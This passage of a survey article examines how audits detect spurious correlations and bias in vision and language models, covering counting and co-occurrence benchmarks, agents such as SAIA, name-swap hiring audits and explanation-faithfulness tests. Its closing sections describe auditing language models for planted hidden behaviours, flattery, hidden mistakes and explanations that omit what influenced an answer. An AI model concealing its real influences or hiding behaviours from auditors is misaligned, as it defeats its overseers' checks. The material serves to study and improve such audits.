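5. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the feature.

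That left 124 types of spurious correlation, each with the original question and ten generated pictures that contain the spurious feature. In one, a person walking with ski poles seems to be skiing.

The last filter may have let some of the 124 types through by luck. With ten pictures in each group, a 30-point gap is a difference of three pictures. If the feature made no difference and a model were right half the time, it would still show a gap at least that large about 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would do so about a third of the time. The pictures in the two groups also aren't matched pairs, because the generator made each one from scratch.

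The published version of the study tested 15 models. The table gives the accuracy of four of them, in percent:

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

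GPT-4o's score on the original SpuriVerse questions means little, because the researchers chose questions it had got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative. All were worse than guessing, so these models tended to choose particular wrong answers, presumably often the same ones as GPT-4o. The comparison with ordinary questions overstates the effect of the features, because the ordinary questions are different and probably easier. SpuriVerse also doesn't show how common such mistakes are. Its 124 types come from about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, but the filters must have removed many real cases.

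Prompting GPT-4o to watch for spurious features and describe them first raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16% to 42%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones by 2 points. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures for most of the 124 types and tested it on types it had not seen. Accuracy on those rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Mixing ordinary questions into the training gave 64.8% on the unseen types and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

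They infer that the model learned a general skill of ignoring distractions, and that part of models' usual performance comes from shortcuts. But the tempting answer was wrong in every training example, and a model that learned to avoid the obvious answer would also improve on unseen types and get worse on ordinary questions. Pictures in which the feature points to the right answer, such as an umbrella in the rain, would separate the two explanations, because a model that had learned to use the weather itself would still answer "rainy".

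### Objects that usually occur together

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model reports an object because its usual companion is there. They replace one object in a photograph with another that rarely appears in such a scene. A skier becomes a bear, for example, while the skis stay. The editor repaints only a masked region, and people discarded poor results, which left 1,387 edited pictures from 757 originals. The researchers then ask whether the picture contains the companion (skis), an absent object that often accompanies the one they removed (a snowboard), and the new object (a bear). The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after the edit:

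| Model | Companion, still there | Absent object | New object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 91.0 → 85.6 | 75.2 → 85.4 | 92.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9 → 86.1 | 72.4 → 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 → 73.8 | 87.4 → 87.7 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 → 75.5 | 91.0 → 92.5 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0 → 68.2 | 97.6 → 98.1 | 72.7 |

Xu and colleagues read the fall in the first column and the rise in the second as effects of co-occurrence. Without the skier, a model is less confident that the skis are present and less likely to hallucinate a snowboard. This explanation fits the Kimi-VL results well. However, both changes would also appear if odd or slightly damaged pictures made a model answer "no" more often, whatever the question. All nine models in the study moved towards "no" on both questions. The researchers deliberately widened the mask, which may also have damaged some of the companion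 objects. A placebo edit that replaced the skier with another skier would measure these effects.

They treat a low score on the new object as further evidence of spurious correlation, but that score also needs a baseline. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 27.3% of the new objects and 30% of the ordinary companion objects in the unedited photographs. Six of the nine models recognised the out-of-place object more often than the ordinary one. Of the other three, only InternVL2.5 did much worse on the out-of-place object, by 18 points.

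CLIP can also assign an object the colour of another object beside it. Fathi and colleagues tested a version of CLIP on choosing the colour of one fruit or vegetable in a picture of two. The model was right for about 96% of objects shown alone, but with a second object present it was right only 11% of the time and chose the second object's colour 87% of the time. For a strawberry beside a banana, "a yellow strawberry and another object" can score higher than the same text with "red", probably because the word "strawberry" already accounts for the red in the picture and "yellow" accounts for the rest. When the objects had unnatural colours, such as a purple banana, the model chose the right colour 62% of the time and the second object's colour 36% of the time. The error therefore depends on both the second object and the colour the model associates with the first.

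### Counting what isn't usually there

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested expectation directly. They added a leg to 91 animals, a fourth stripe to a three-stripe shoe logo, and a star or stripe to national flags, or took one away, and asked models to count. Image generators made the animals and logos, and people rejected unclear pictures. Code drew the rest. The five models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered every question about 66 unmodified pictures correctly. On the altered pictures their accuracy was 17.05% on average, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual value. The average accuracy for each kind of picture, in percent, was:

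| What the researchers altered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Legs of an animal | 2.1 |
| Rows or columns of a game board | 2.3 |
| Parts of a logo | 6.1 |
| Stars or stripes of a flag | 9.3 |
| One cell in a patterned grid | 22.4 |
| Pieces on a chessboard | 26.3 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 |

The illusion questions are yes-or-no, so guessing scores 50%, and half of their pictures show the ordinary illusion. Without the illusions the average is 11.4%, so the models did even worse on counting than the overall average.

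The perfect score on unmodified pictures shows that the models can give the correct number of legs for a chicken, but not that they can count them, since a model that recognised the animal and recalled the number would also score 100%. Part of the test is also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time pressure.

In the patterned grids, the number of dots or strokes in each cell follows a rule, except in one cell. The researchers invented the grids, so the models can't have learned from the web what to expect in them. In 43% of answers, the models gave the number that the rule predicted for the odd cell. Here the neighbouring cells create the expectation, so the effects of context and expectation can't be separated.

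### A spurious feature or an overriding prior?

For the question "how many legs?", the species of the animal is a spurious feature, since only the legs in the picture make an answer right. A model that answered from the species alone, whatever the legs looked like, would be using a shortcut. But knowing the species is also useful evidence when a leg is hidden or blurred. In that case a sensible observer combines a *prior*, the probability before looking, with what the picture shows:

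$$\frac{P(3\mid x)}{P(2\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid 3)}{P(x\mid 2)}\times\frac{P(3)}{P(2)}$$

Suppose one chicken in 10,000 has three legs. If the picture $x$ is 1,000 times as likely given three legs as given two, the odds are still ten to one in favour of two, and "two" is a reasonable answer. If the picture is a million times as likely given three, the odds are a hundred to one in favour of three. A model whose prior overrides the image still uses the evidence from the legs but gives it too little weight.

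A third possibility is that the models simply count badly. These explanations predict different results:

- If a model can't count, its errors should fall on various wrong numbers.
- If it uses a shortcut, its answer shouldn't depend on how visible the change is.
- If it weighs a prior, clearer evidence should change its answer, and so should a warning that the pictures are unusual.

The best evidence comes from *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models, several of them released in 2026, on 554 matched pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Most of the numbers to count were small. Choosing from four answers, the models were right about 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. They gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. People were right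 about 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones, but these figures are based on majority votes of 25 people, so they overstate how accurate one person would be.

Poor counting can't explain that concentration on one number, and it also fits poorly with how accuracy changed as the number of things to count rose. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% with two things to 20% with seven or more. On ordinary pictures it didn't fall, which suggests that the models were often giving the number from memory there.

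However, poor counting does contribute. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, the share of usual answers fell by 41 percentage points but the share of right answers rose by only 21, so many of the answers that changed must have become wrong in some other way.

The models were right about half of the altered pictures in CounterCount, so a pure shortcut doesn't explain their answers either. They gave the usual number more often when something was missing (64–67% of cases) than when something had been added (22–36%). A model that weighs evidence should respond less to a missing leg than to an extra ear, because the missing leg leaves only a gap.

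But the models still rely on the prior after being warned that it may not apply. Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw, yet accuracy on the altered images rose by only 4.3 points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the subject harder to recognise, also added 4.3 points. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the picture of the parrot alone must be enough to trigger the expectation.

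The models seem to contain the information they need to count correctly. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image networks, and it got the number of legs right 95% of the time. The classifier might partly be detecting traces of the edit, but CounterCount also found that models attended less to the counted parts when they gave the usual number, and that artificially strengthening this attention reduced the bias. These findings best fit the explanation that a model forms a prior when it recognises the subject and gives that prior too much weight, while poor counting causes some of the remaining errors.

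### Models released in 2026

Newer models still do poorly on the altered pictures in CounterCount. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Both it and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on the altered pictures than the best open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Larger models did better within most families, whereas Vo and colleagues had found that the larger versions of two older open models were more biased than the smaller ones.

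These scores come from models answering without a reasoning phase. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched reasoning on for the four open models, but not for the two commercial ones. This raised the open models' accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points on average. In the earlier test, reasoning helped up to a point, after which longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. The results above for SpuriVerse, Causal-HalBench and the fourth stripe come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they may not hold for current ones.

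A model's failure to detect unusual features matters most where such features are common or are what the user is looking for. A program used by vets will be given images of three-legged dogs, and one used by customs officers to find counterfeit shoes needs to detect an extra stripe.

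## How audits choose which attributes to test

An audit can detect a model's reliance only on the attributes it tests. Balakrishnan's questionnaire, for example, left out earrings. Auditors get their ideas about what to test from five main sources:

| Source | What suggests an attribute | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A list written by people | Experience, law, earlier studies | Anything nobody thought of |
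| Words in captions | Words common in captions of mislabelled photographs | Details that captions leave out |
| Clusters of errors | Groups of similar photographs with many mistakes | Shortcuts that cause few mistakes on the photographs at hand |
| An agent that experiments | The agent's guesses, revised after it sees the model's scores | Ideas the agent wouldn't have, pictures its tools can't make |
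| The model's own explanation | The evidence the model claims to have used | Influences the model doesn't mention |

A written list of attributes is enough when the auditor already has a reason to care about particular ones, such as race in a hiring tool. It is less useful for finding out which attributes a model uses. Software can lengthen the list; LANCE, for example, uses a language model to vary captions. In *MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024), one model tags everything visible in a photograph, and a language model removes the tags that define the category. The remaining tags are candidates for spurious features, but they describe the photographs, so an auditor still has to test whether a classifier uses them.

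### Captions and clusters of errors

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, start from a classifier's mistakes. A captioning model describes the photographs that the classifier mislabelled, and a program extracts the words that recur. CLIP then scores each word $a$ by comparing its average similarity to the mislabelled and the correctly labelled photographs of the category:

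$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, \text{mislabelled}) - \text{sim}(a, \text{correct})$$

For a waterbird classifier, "bird" scored near zero because it fits both groups, while "bamboo" scored 2.85. The method also found known shortcuts, such as a blond-hair classifier's use of apparent gender. In ImageNet, it produced "flower" for photographs of ants that a classifier had labelled "bee".

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a word's score and the classifier's accuracy on photographs that match the word. This is weaker support than it seems, because they compute both numbers from the same CLIP similarities and both measure how well the word separates mistakes from correct answers. Neither number shows that what the word describes caused the mistakes. If a classifier mislabels ants on flowers, for example, the ants may also be smaller in those pictures. An auditor could test whether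 the flower matters by replacing it while keeping the same ant.

The words can also mislead an auditor about what to edit. For photographs of wardrobes in homes in low-income countries, the method produced "cave". The rooms in the photographs are dark, so an auditor who put wardrobes in caves would test the wrong attribute.

Algorithms for *slice discovery* look for groups of similar photographs on which a model makes many mistakes. As *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out, the user doesn't have to guess which kinds of photographs the model gets wrong. But someone has to work out what the photographs in a group have in common, and the obvious answer may be wrong. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) notes that a model that does badly on a discovered group often does no worse than usual across all the photographs that fit the group's description.

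Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of bird photographs. An algorithm that selects photographs partly because the classifier mislabelled them returns a group of 20 birds in snow, 16 of them mislabelled. The group's high error rate is weak evidence that snow causes the mistakes. The full collection contains 400 birds in snow, and the classifier mislabelled only 40 of them, the usual 10%.

Researchers usually can't check such groups against a correct answer, because natural errors don't come with one. Separate groups also need not be separate faults. *HiBug2* (2025) found that repairing a model's performance on one group also improved it on groups that shared a tag, such as the object's colour. To get a known answer, *Domino* (2022) builds datasets in which models do badly on certain groups, with a set strength of correlation. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores a method by finding the discovered group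 that best matches each true group, then counting how many of the discovered group's ten top-ranked photographs belong to the true one. It also reports the share of the true group that was found, because all ten photographs can be right even if the method missed most of the group.

Some recent methods choose attributes by examining the model's internal concepts. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, rank a classifier's internal concepts without needing labels for the spurious feature. On celebrity portraits, the concept directions they found only partly matched the recorded gender attribute, but suppressing the top-ranked ones raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 10.4 points. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts that a model associates with a category but that rarely appear with it in three combined photograph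 collections. This method would miss a cue that is common in all three, as grass probably is for cows.

Captions and clusters can't reveal a shortcut if no photograph breaks the usual correlation between the feature and the label. An investigator who makes new pictures can break that correlation.

### An agent that runs experiments

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and choosing its next step from the results. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built one called MAIA, which writes short programs to generate and edit pictures and read another network's response. They used it mainly to describe single units inside vision models, but also to look for biases in an ImageNet classifier, where it found only broad kinds of failure. They concluded that MAIA still needed a person to steer it away from confirmation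 bias and from conclusions based on a few pictures.

SAIA, the agent with which Li and colleagues examined CLIP and YOLOv8, adds a check on its own conclusion. It works as follows:

1. SAIA receives a model and a target, such as "teddy bear". Its instructions ask it to find biases and suggest four kinds: context, demographics, technical conditions such as lighting, and other spurious correlations.
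2. It proposes attributes that might affect the score. It can look at the ImageNet photographs with the highest scores for ideas.
3. It generates new pictures or edits existing ones to test each idea, for instance by changing the colour of a suit, and reads the model's scores.
4. It revises its ideas until it reaches a conclusion, for example that the model favours teddy bears in educational settings.
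5. A separate language model writes ten descriptions of teddy bears in such settings and ten of teddy bears elsewhere. An image generator draws all 20, and the model scores them.
6. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA studies the pictures and starts again. In this case the highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear, so it turned to that idea.

SAIA runs for at most ten rounds, then reports the conclusion that best matched the model's scores. Most runs ended after two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3, so one run for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories would cost at most about $3,000. Each run usually reports only one conclusion about its category.

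### Models with a known answer

To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors with *planted reliance*, a dependence added so that the right answer is known. Each detector combines two existing networks, one that finds the object and one that checks for an attribute, such as whether a bus is red or the person wearing a tie is a man. If the attribute is missing, the detector lowers its score. The 18 kinds of dependence cover colour, material, setting, the object's state, and the age or gender of people nearby. Some reverse a familiar association. For example, one detector scores aprons higher when men wear them.

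Li and colleagues compared SAIA with a version of MAIA that had the same language model and tools, so the main difference was the self-check. They also compared SAIA with the best of ten runs of that version, and with a method that only describes the highest-scoring photographs. They graded each conclusion by using it to predict which of 20 new pictures would score high. SAIA's grades rose with each round and passed those of all three alternatives, but they were lower for weaker dependences and for the reversed associations.

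This grade favours SAIA because the agent revises its answer until it does well on a self-check that uses almost the same procedure. Picking the best of ten MAIA runs gives MAIA a similar advantage, but SAIA still did better. Li and colleagues also asked a language model which of two descriptions was closer to the planted one. It chose SAIA's about 60% of the time against each alternative, a modest lead over the 50% expected if there were no difference.

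Ten further detectors had two planted attributes each. Five gave a high score only if both were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach. The other five accepted either one. The table shows how many of the five detectors each agent got right:

| Attributes found | Both needed: SAIA | Both needed: MAIA | Either enough: SAIA | Either enough: MAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
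| Neither | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the detectors that needed both, but in only 20% of those that accepted either. These percentages are rough because each group had only five detectors, but there is good reason to expect a difference. When a detector needs both attributes, a conclusion that mentions only wood fails the self-check, because wooden benches away from beaches score low. The same conclusion passes when either attribute is enough, because all wooden benches score high and most other benches score low, since they aren't on beaches.

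Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. This can explain only one of its four failures, since in the other three it found neither attribute. Another cause is that changing only the wood or only the beach doesn't lower the score of a wooden bench on a beach, much as the classifier that used both grass and fences kept the label "cow" after either edit alone. SAIA concluded that the bench detector preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, and such benches are often wooden.

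Planted reliance of this kind is probably easier to find than reliance that a network learned by itself. Each detector depends on something with a short English name, which suits an agent that forms its hypotheses in words. The agent's instructions also give white dogs and surfboards on beaches as examples, which may point it towards colour and setting, both among the planted dependences. A trained network may use many weak cues at once, including some that are hard to name, such as compression traces. SAIA would therefore probably succeed less often in practice than it does on these detectors.

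Other researchers plant a signal in the training data and let the network learn to depend on it, as with the copyright tags and the smile classifier. This is more like natural reliance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used such models to test three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the planted signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested a dependence in models that had none. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some explanations may still work, and measures this by comparing explanations of models with and without the planted signal.

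SAIA's test has no such clean models. All 130 detectors have a planted dependence, and the agent is instructed to reveal biases. The test therefore measures how well SAIA finds planted dependences, but not how often it would report a bias in a model without one.

### Teachers and pedestrians

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on real models. Besides the classrooms and crosswalks described earlier, it reported that CLIP relies on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists and YOLOv8 on viewing angle to detect people on bikes. They also checked each finding on real photographs with and without the attribute. The table gives the average score with the attribute and then without it:

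| Model and target | Attribute | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Angled or rear view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The differences are all in the same direction in the generated pictures and the real photographs, so the image generator alone is unlikely to have produced them. But neither comparison uses matched pairs. The self-check generates each picture from its own description, and the real photographs show different people in different places. Pedestrians on crosswalks may be closer to the camera, better lit or more fully visible than pedestrians elsewhere, and any of these would raise a detector's score. The gap for pedestrians was twice as large in the photographs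 as in the generated pictures, as expected if the photographs differed in more than the crosswalk.

A cleaner check would remove the stripes from the road in each picture and leave the person unchanged. SAIA already uses an editing tool to test its hypotheses, so it could use the same tool for the final check. The classroom is harder to test because a teacher pictured elsewhere may look like any other person, and a lower score for "teacher" would then be reasonable.

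With ten pictures in each group, an irrelevant attribute can also pass a check by chance, and repeated rounds make this more likely. If an irrelevant attribute had a 5% chance of passing one check, an agent that kept proposing irrelevant attributes would have a 19% chance of getting at least one through in four rounds and a 40% chance in ten. Testing on a new set of pictures, drawn after the agent has stopped, would correct for this selection.

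The agent's own expectations can also affect which attributes it tests. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did worse on the reversed associations because its language model has learned the usual ones. Image generators can have similar biases. When asked for a person wearing a tie, theirs almost always drew a man, so an agent using it would seldom see a woman in a tie unless it asked for one. To test the effect, they controlled how often the generator drew men while SAIA examined a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man. SAIA found the dependence every time, but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men.

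### Testing the reasons a model gives

An auditor can get hypotheses from a vision-language model by asking it to explain its answer. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, treat that explanation as a claim to test. They edit the evidence it cites, ask the model again, and have another language model judge the new answer and explanation. For example, a model may identify an object as a racket and cite its strings as the reason. If an editor replaces the strings with a solid surface and the model still cites them, its explanation doesn't fit the edited picture. EDCT-Bench, the successor to this work, uses the same method.

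Under the 2025 version, the output was supposed to change whenever the edit altered the cited evidence. This is too strict if other evidence supports the same answer. One of its sample edits turns a male firefighter into a woman and replaces the hose with a cello. If she still wears the full protective gear, "firefighter" remains a sensible answer. The sample also changes two things, although the instructions allow only one change.

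The 2026 version, EDCT-Bench, accepts an unchanged answer if the rest of the picture supports it and the explanation no longer cites what the edit removed. An edit scores 1 if both the answer and the explanation fit the new picture, and 0 otherwise. Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. Average scores ranged from 0.44 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every model did worst on spatial relations. After the first edit, Gemini's answer fitted the picture 71% of the time and its explanation 61% of the time, so it sometimes gave an acceptable answer for a reason that no longer held.

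The scores agree fairly well with human judgement. Two people each scored the same 100 edits and agreed on 88, and the automatic score matched them on 83 of those. Differences between models are less certain. Five runs of the whole test on Gemini averaged 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and GLM-4.6V, the next best model, scored 0.57. Scores in the 2025 test, which covered 120 questions and five models, also depended on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same company, and 0.56 when it was Qwen3-235B. The next best model scored 0.56.

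A low score may mean that the model did not use the evidence it cited, that it failed to detect the edit, or that it reported what such objects usually look like, as models do when they count a chicken's legs. A high score doesn't show that the explanation is complete, because the test edits only what the explanation mentions. If a model's salary estimate depends on a person's gender but its explanation cites the suit and the office, the editor will change only those, and the model can pass. The method is therefore good at catching false claims about evidence but poor at finding the influences a model leaves out, which an audit for spurious features most needs to find.

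### What a finding of no reliance is worth

When an audit finds nothing, the model may not rely on the tested attributes, the audit may have missed a reliance on one of them, or nobody may have tested the right attribute. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that "absence of evidence (from maia) is not evidence of absence". A null result is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how often the audit would have found the reliance if it were there. Auditors can measure this by planting known reliances in models and checking how often the audit finds them.

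Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain kind of shortcut. The audit finds such shortcuts 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of models without one. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has the shortcut falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 9\%$$

If the audit finds such shortcuts only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 28%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing. SAIA's results for pairs of attributes were 80% and 20%, depending on how the attributes combined. An auditor who doesn't know how a model combines attributes can't know which figure applies. The calculation also requires the false-alarm rate, which auditors can't measure using only models with planted reliance.

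For a single named attribute, a null result can be informative. Suppose an auditor replaces the backgrounds of 1,000 photographs, and the model goes from right to wrong on 12 and from wrong to right on 10. Accuracy falls by 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.7. The auditor can conclude that these backgrounds lower the model's accuracy by at most about one point on photographs like these.

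This limit applies only to the edits the auditor made. It doesn't cover other backgrounds, backgrounds changed together with something else, or attributes nobody edited. A report of a null result is therefore most useful if it gives the attributes tested, the largest effect consistent with the data for each, and how often the same audit found planted reliance of a similar kind and strength. Without the list of attributes, a reader can't tell whether an auditor tested earrings and found no effect or never tested them.

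## Image-edit audits as a precedent for behavioural audits of AI systems

Changing one detail and comparing the responses is an older method than image editing. Researchers in Britain were sending employers fictitious job applications as early as 1970, though their studies were small. The experiment that later work usually cites is the one by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*

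### Résumés with altered names

In earlier American audits, researchers sent pairs of people to job interviews, one white and one Black or Hispanic. The two could never be alike in everything an employer might notice, and they knew the purpose of the study, which could affect how they behaved. Written applications avoid both problems. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, usually four per advertisement. They randomly assigned Black-sounding names such as Lakisha Washington to two of the four and white-sounding names such as Emily Walsh to the other two. Employers called back 10.08% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.70% of those with Black-sounding names. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a white-sounding name raised it as much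 as about eight extra years of experience.

They also tested whether the names signalled race. They picked names that were far more common among Black babies or among white babies in Massachusetts birth records, then showed résumés to people in public places in Chicago and asked about the applicant's race. They dropped names that people didn't read as intended, such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but which many people don't see that way. To find out whether employers were reacting to social class, they compared callback rates with the education of the mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relationship. They also removed the sender's details from each fax so that employers couldn't see that all four applications came from the same place.

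Kline, Rose and Walters later sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and found a racial gap of 2.1 percentage points in employer contact rates (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*).

The methods in Shukla's thesis on counterfactual images centre on the idea behind the "John" and "Jennifer" experiment in *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues, 2012). Of the 127 professors, 63 judged John and 64 judged Jennifer. The average salary they offered was $30,238 for John and $26,508 for Jennifer.

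That result has not held up. *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?* reports three experiments with the same methods and materials, in which professors tended to favour the woman, though the effect was smaller than the original one. About 1,100 professors from 55 institutions took part, according to *REVERSAL*, a combative essay by one of the replication's authors. The replication used the same design, so the design wasn't at fault. But each professor saw only one version of the application, so the original study compared two groups of about 60 people, and chance can produce a large difference between groups of that size.

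### Changing a name in a prompt

A language model is easier to audit than a professor, because it can judge both versions of an application without remembering the first. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) modelled its audit directly on the field experiments. It used pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name, matched them to 6,006 real job postings, and asked 14 language models to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for race, and most judged twice as many for gender. The table shows the gaps for some of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured white-sounding or male names.

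| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names about as much as the employers in the study by Kline and colleagues did. The 13 newer models either favoured Black-sounding names or showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that the bias reversed because companies changed how they train their models to behave, but they tested only one model from 2023, so they can't show that older models in general favoured white applicants.

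The largest racial gap was −3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. This model gave different answers to the two applications in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, so most of the differences cancelled out. Some may have come from changing the name, regardless of the race it suggests. Testing pairs with two white-sounding names would have shown how many.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, included placebos of this kind. They tested whether the form of the question affects the result, because a benchmark about charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applications for jobs, loans and emergency care from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on each, and ranked applicants in groups of four. Across 40,726 requests,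 none of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

To see what gaps they might have missed, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial ones to some of the rankings and tried to recover them. They estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero. Because the effects in dispute are smaller than 0.10, they collected more hiring rankings. These ruled out a penalty as large as the largest in the charity benchmark, though only for hiring. In the ratings, applicants with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher, about half the effect the benchmark had reported.

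The order of the applicants mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places. In standard deviations, this is about twice the largest demographic effect on the rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

The two audits conflict less than they seem to. Both included Qwen3.5-397B, for which Gao and colleagues found a racial gap of 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over five models, so a gap that size in one model would shift their average by only 0.2 points, which is within their margin of error. Other audits' results also differ. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), one found that models gave worse advice to people with names associated with racial minorities and women, while another found that hiring and salary recommendations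 favoured white women.

### Adding an irrelevant hint

An auditor can also use a changed detail to test the reasons a model gives. Suppose the auditor adds an irrelevant hint to 1,000 exam questions, such as a remark that a friend thinks the answer is C, and the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them. Repeated runs without the hint show that it would have switched to that answer on 50 of these anyway, so the hint caused about 150 of the changes. If 60 of the 200 explanations mention the hint, the model left it out in at least 90 of the 150 cases.

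This test detects influences that an explanation omits. Ding and colleagues can't detect these because they edit only the evidence that a model cites. But the test works only if the hint changes some of the answers. It also needs the baseline, since the auditor would otherwise attribute all 200 changes to the hint.

### Audits that hold a conversation

Many worrying behaviours, such as flattering a user or hiding a mistake, may appear only over a longer exchange. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one language model to test another. As *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes, an auditor model invents a situation and plays everyone in it, including the user and any software tools. The target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor starts from a short *seed instruction* that specifies the kind of audit. In the version that *Improving Evaluation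 Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tested, the auditor could take up to 30 turns.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, much as Li and colleagues tested their agent on detectors deliberately made to rely on certain features. In one condition, an investigating agent receives results from Petri, which runs three conversations with the model from each of 106 seed instructions, about 318 in all. A judge scores each conversation for concerning or bizarre behaviour. The agent sees summaries of the 50 highest-scoring conversations and can read the full transcripts.

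This is a search rather than an audit with matched pairs. The 50 conversations show what the model can be led to do, but not how often it does it, since the other 268 may have been ordinary. They also do not show what caused the behaviour. To find the cause, an auditor would have to take a conversation in which the model misbehaved, change one detail, and run it again. Researchers have also extended Petri to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, which requires conversations that resemble ordinary use.

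### The case for the comparison

Both Gao and colleagues and Vohra and Ravikiran trace their designs to the résumé studies, not to image audits. Ding and colleagues extended a test of written explanations to images. The case for treating image audits as a precedent therefore depends on how similar the methods are, and there are three good reasons to take it seriously.

Image audits need only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers could measure the failures of Amazon's face recognition service on sunglasses and masks without knowing anything about the network behind it. Most outsiders can likewise query a commercial language model but can't inspect its network.

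Image audits also give causal evidence. Photos of huskies on snow may differ from photos of huskies on grass in more than the ground. Similarly, if a company finds in its records that its assistant gives shorter answers to people with certain names, those people may be asking different questions. Sending the same question under two names rules out that explanation.

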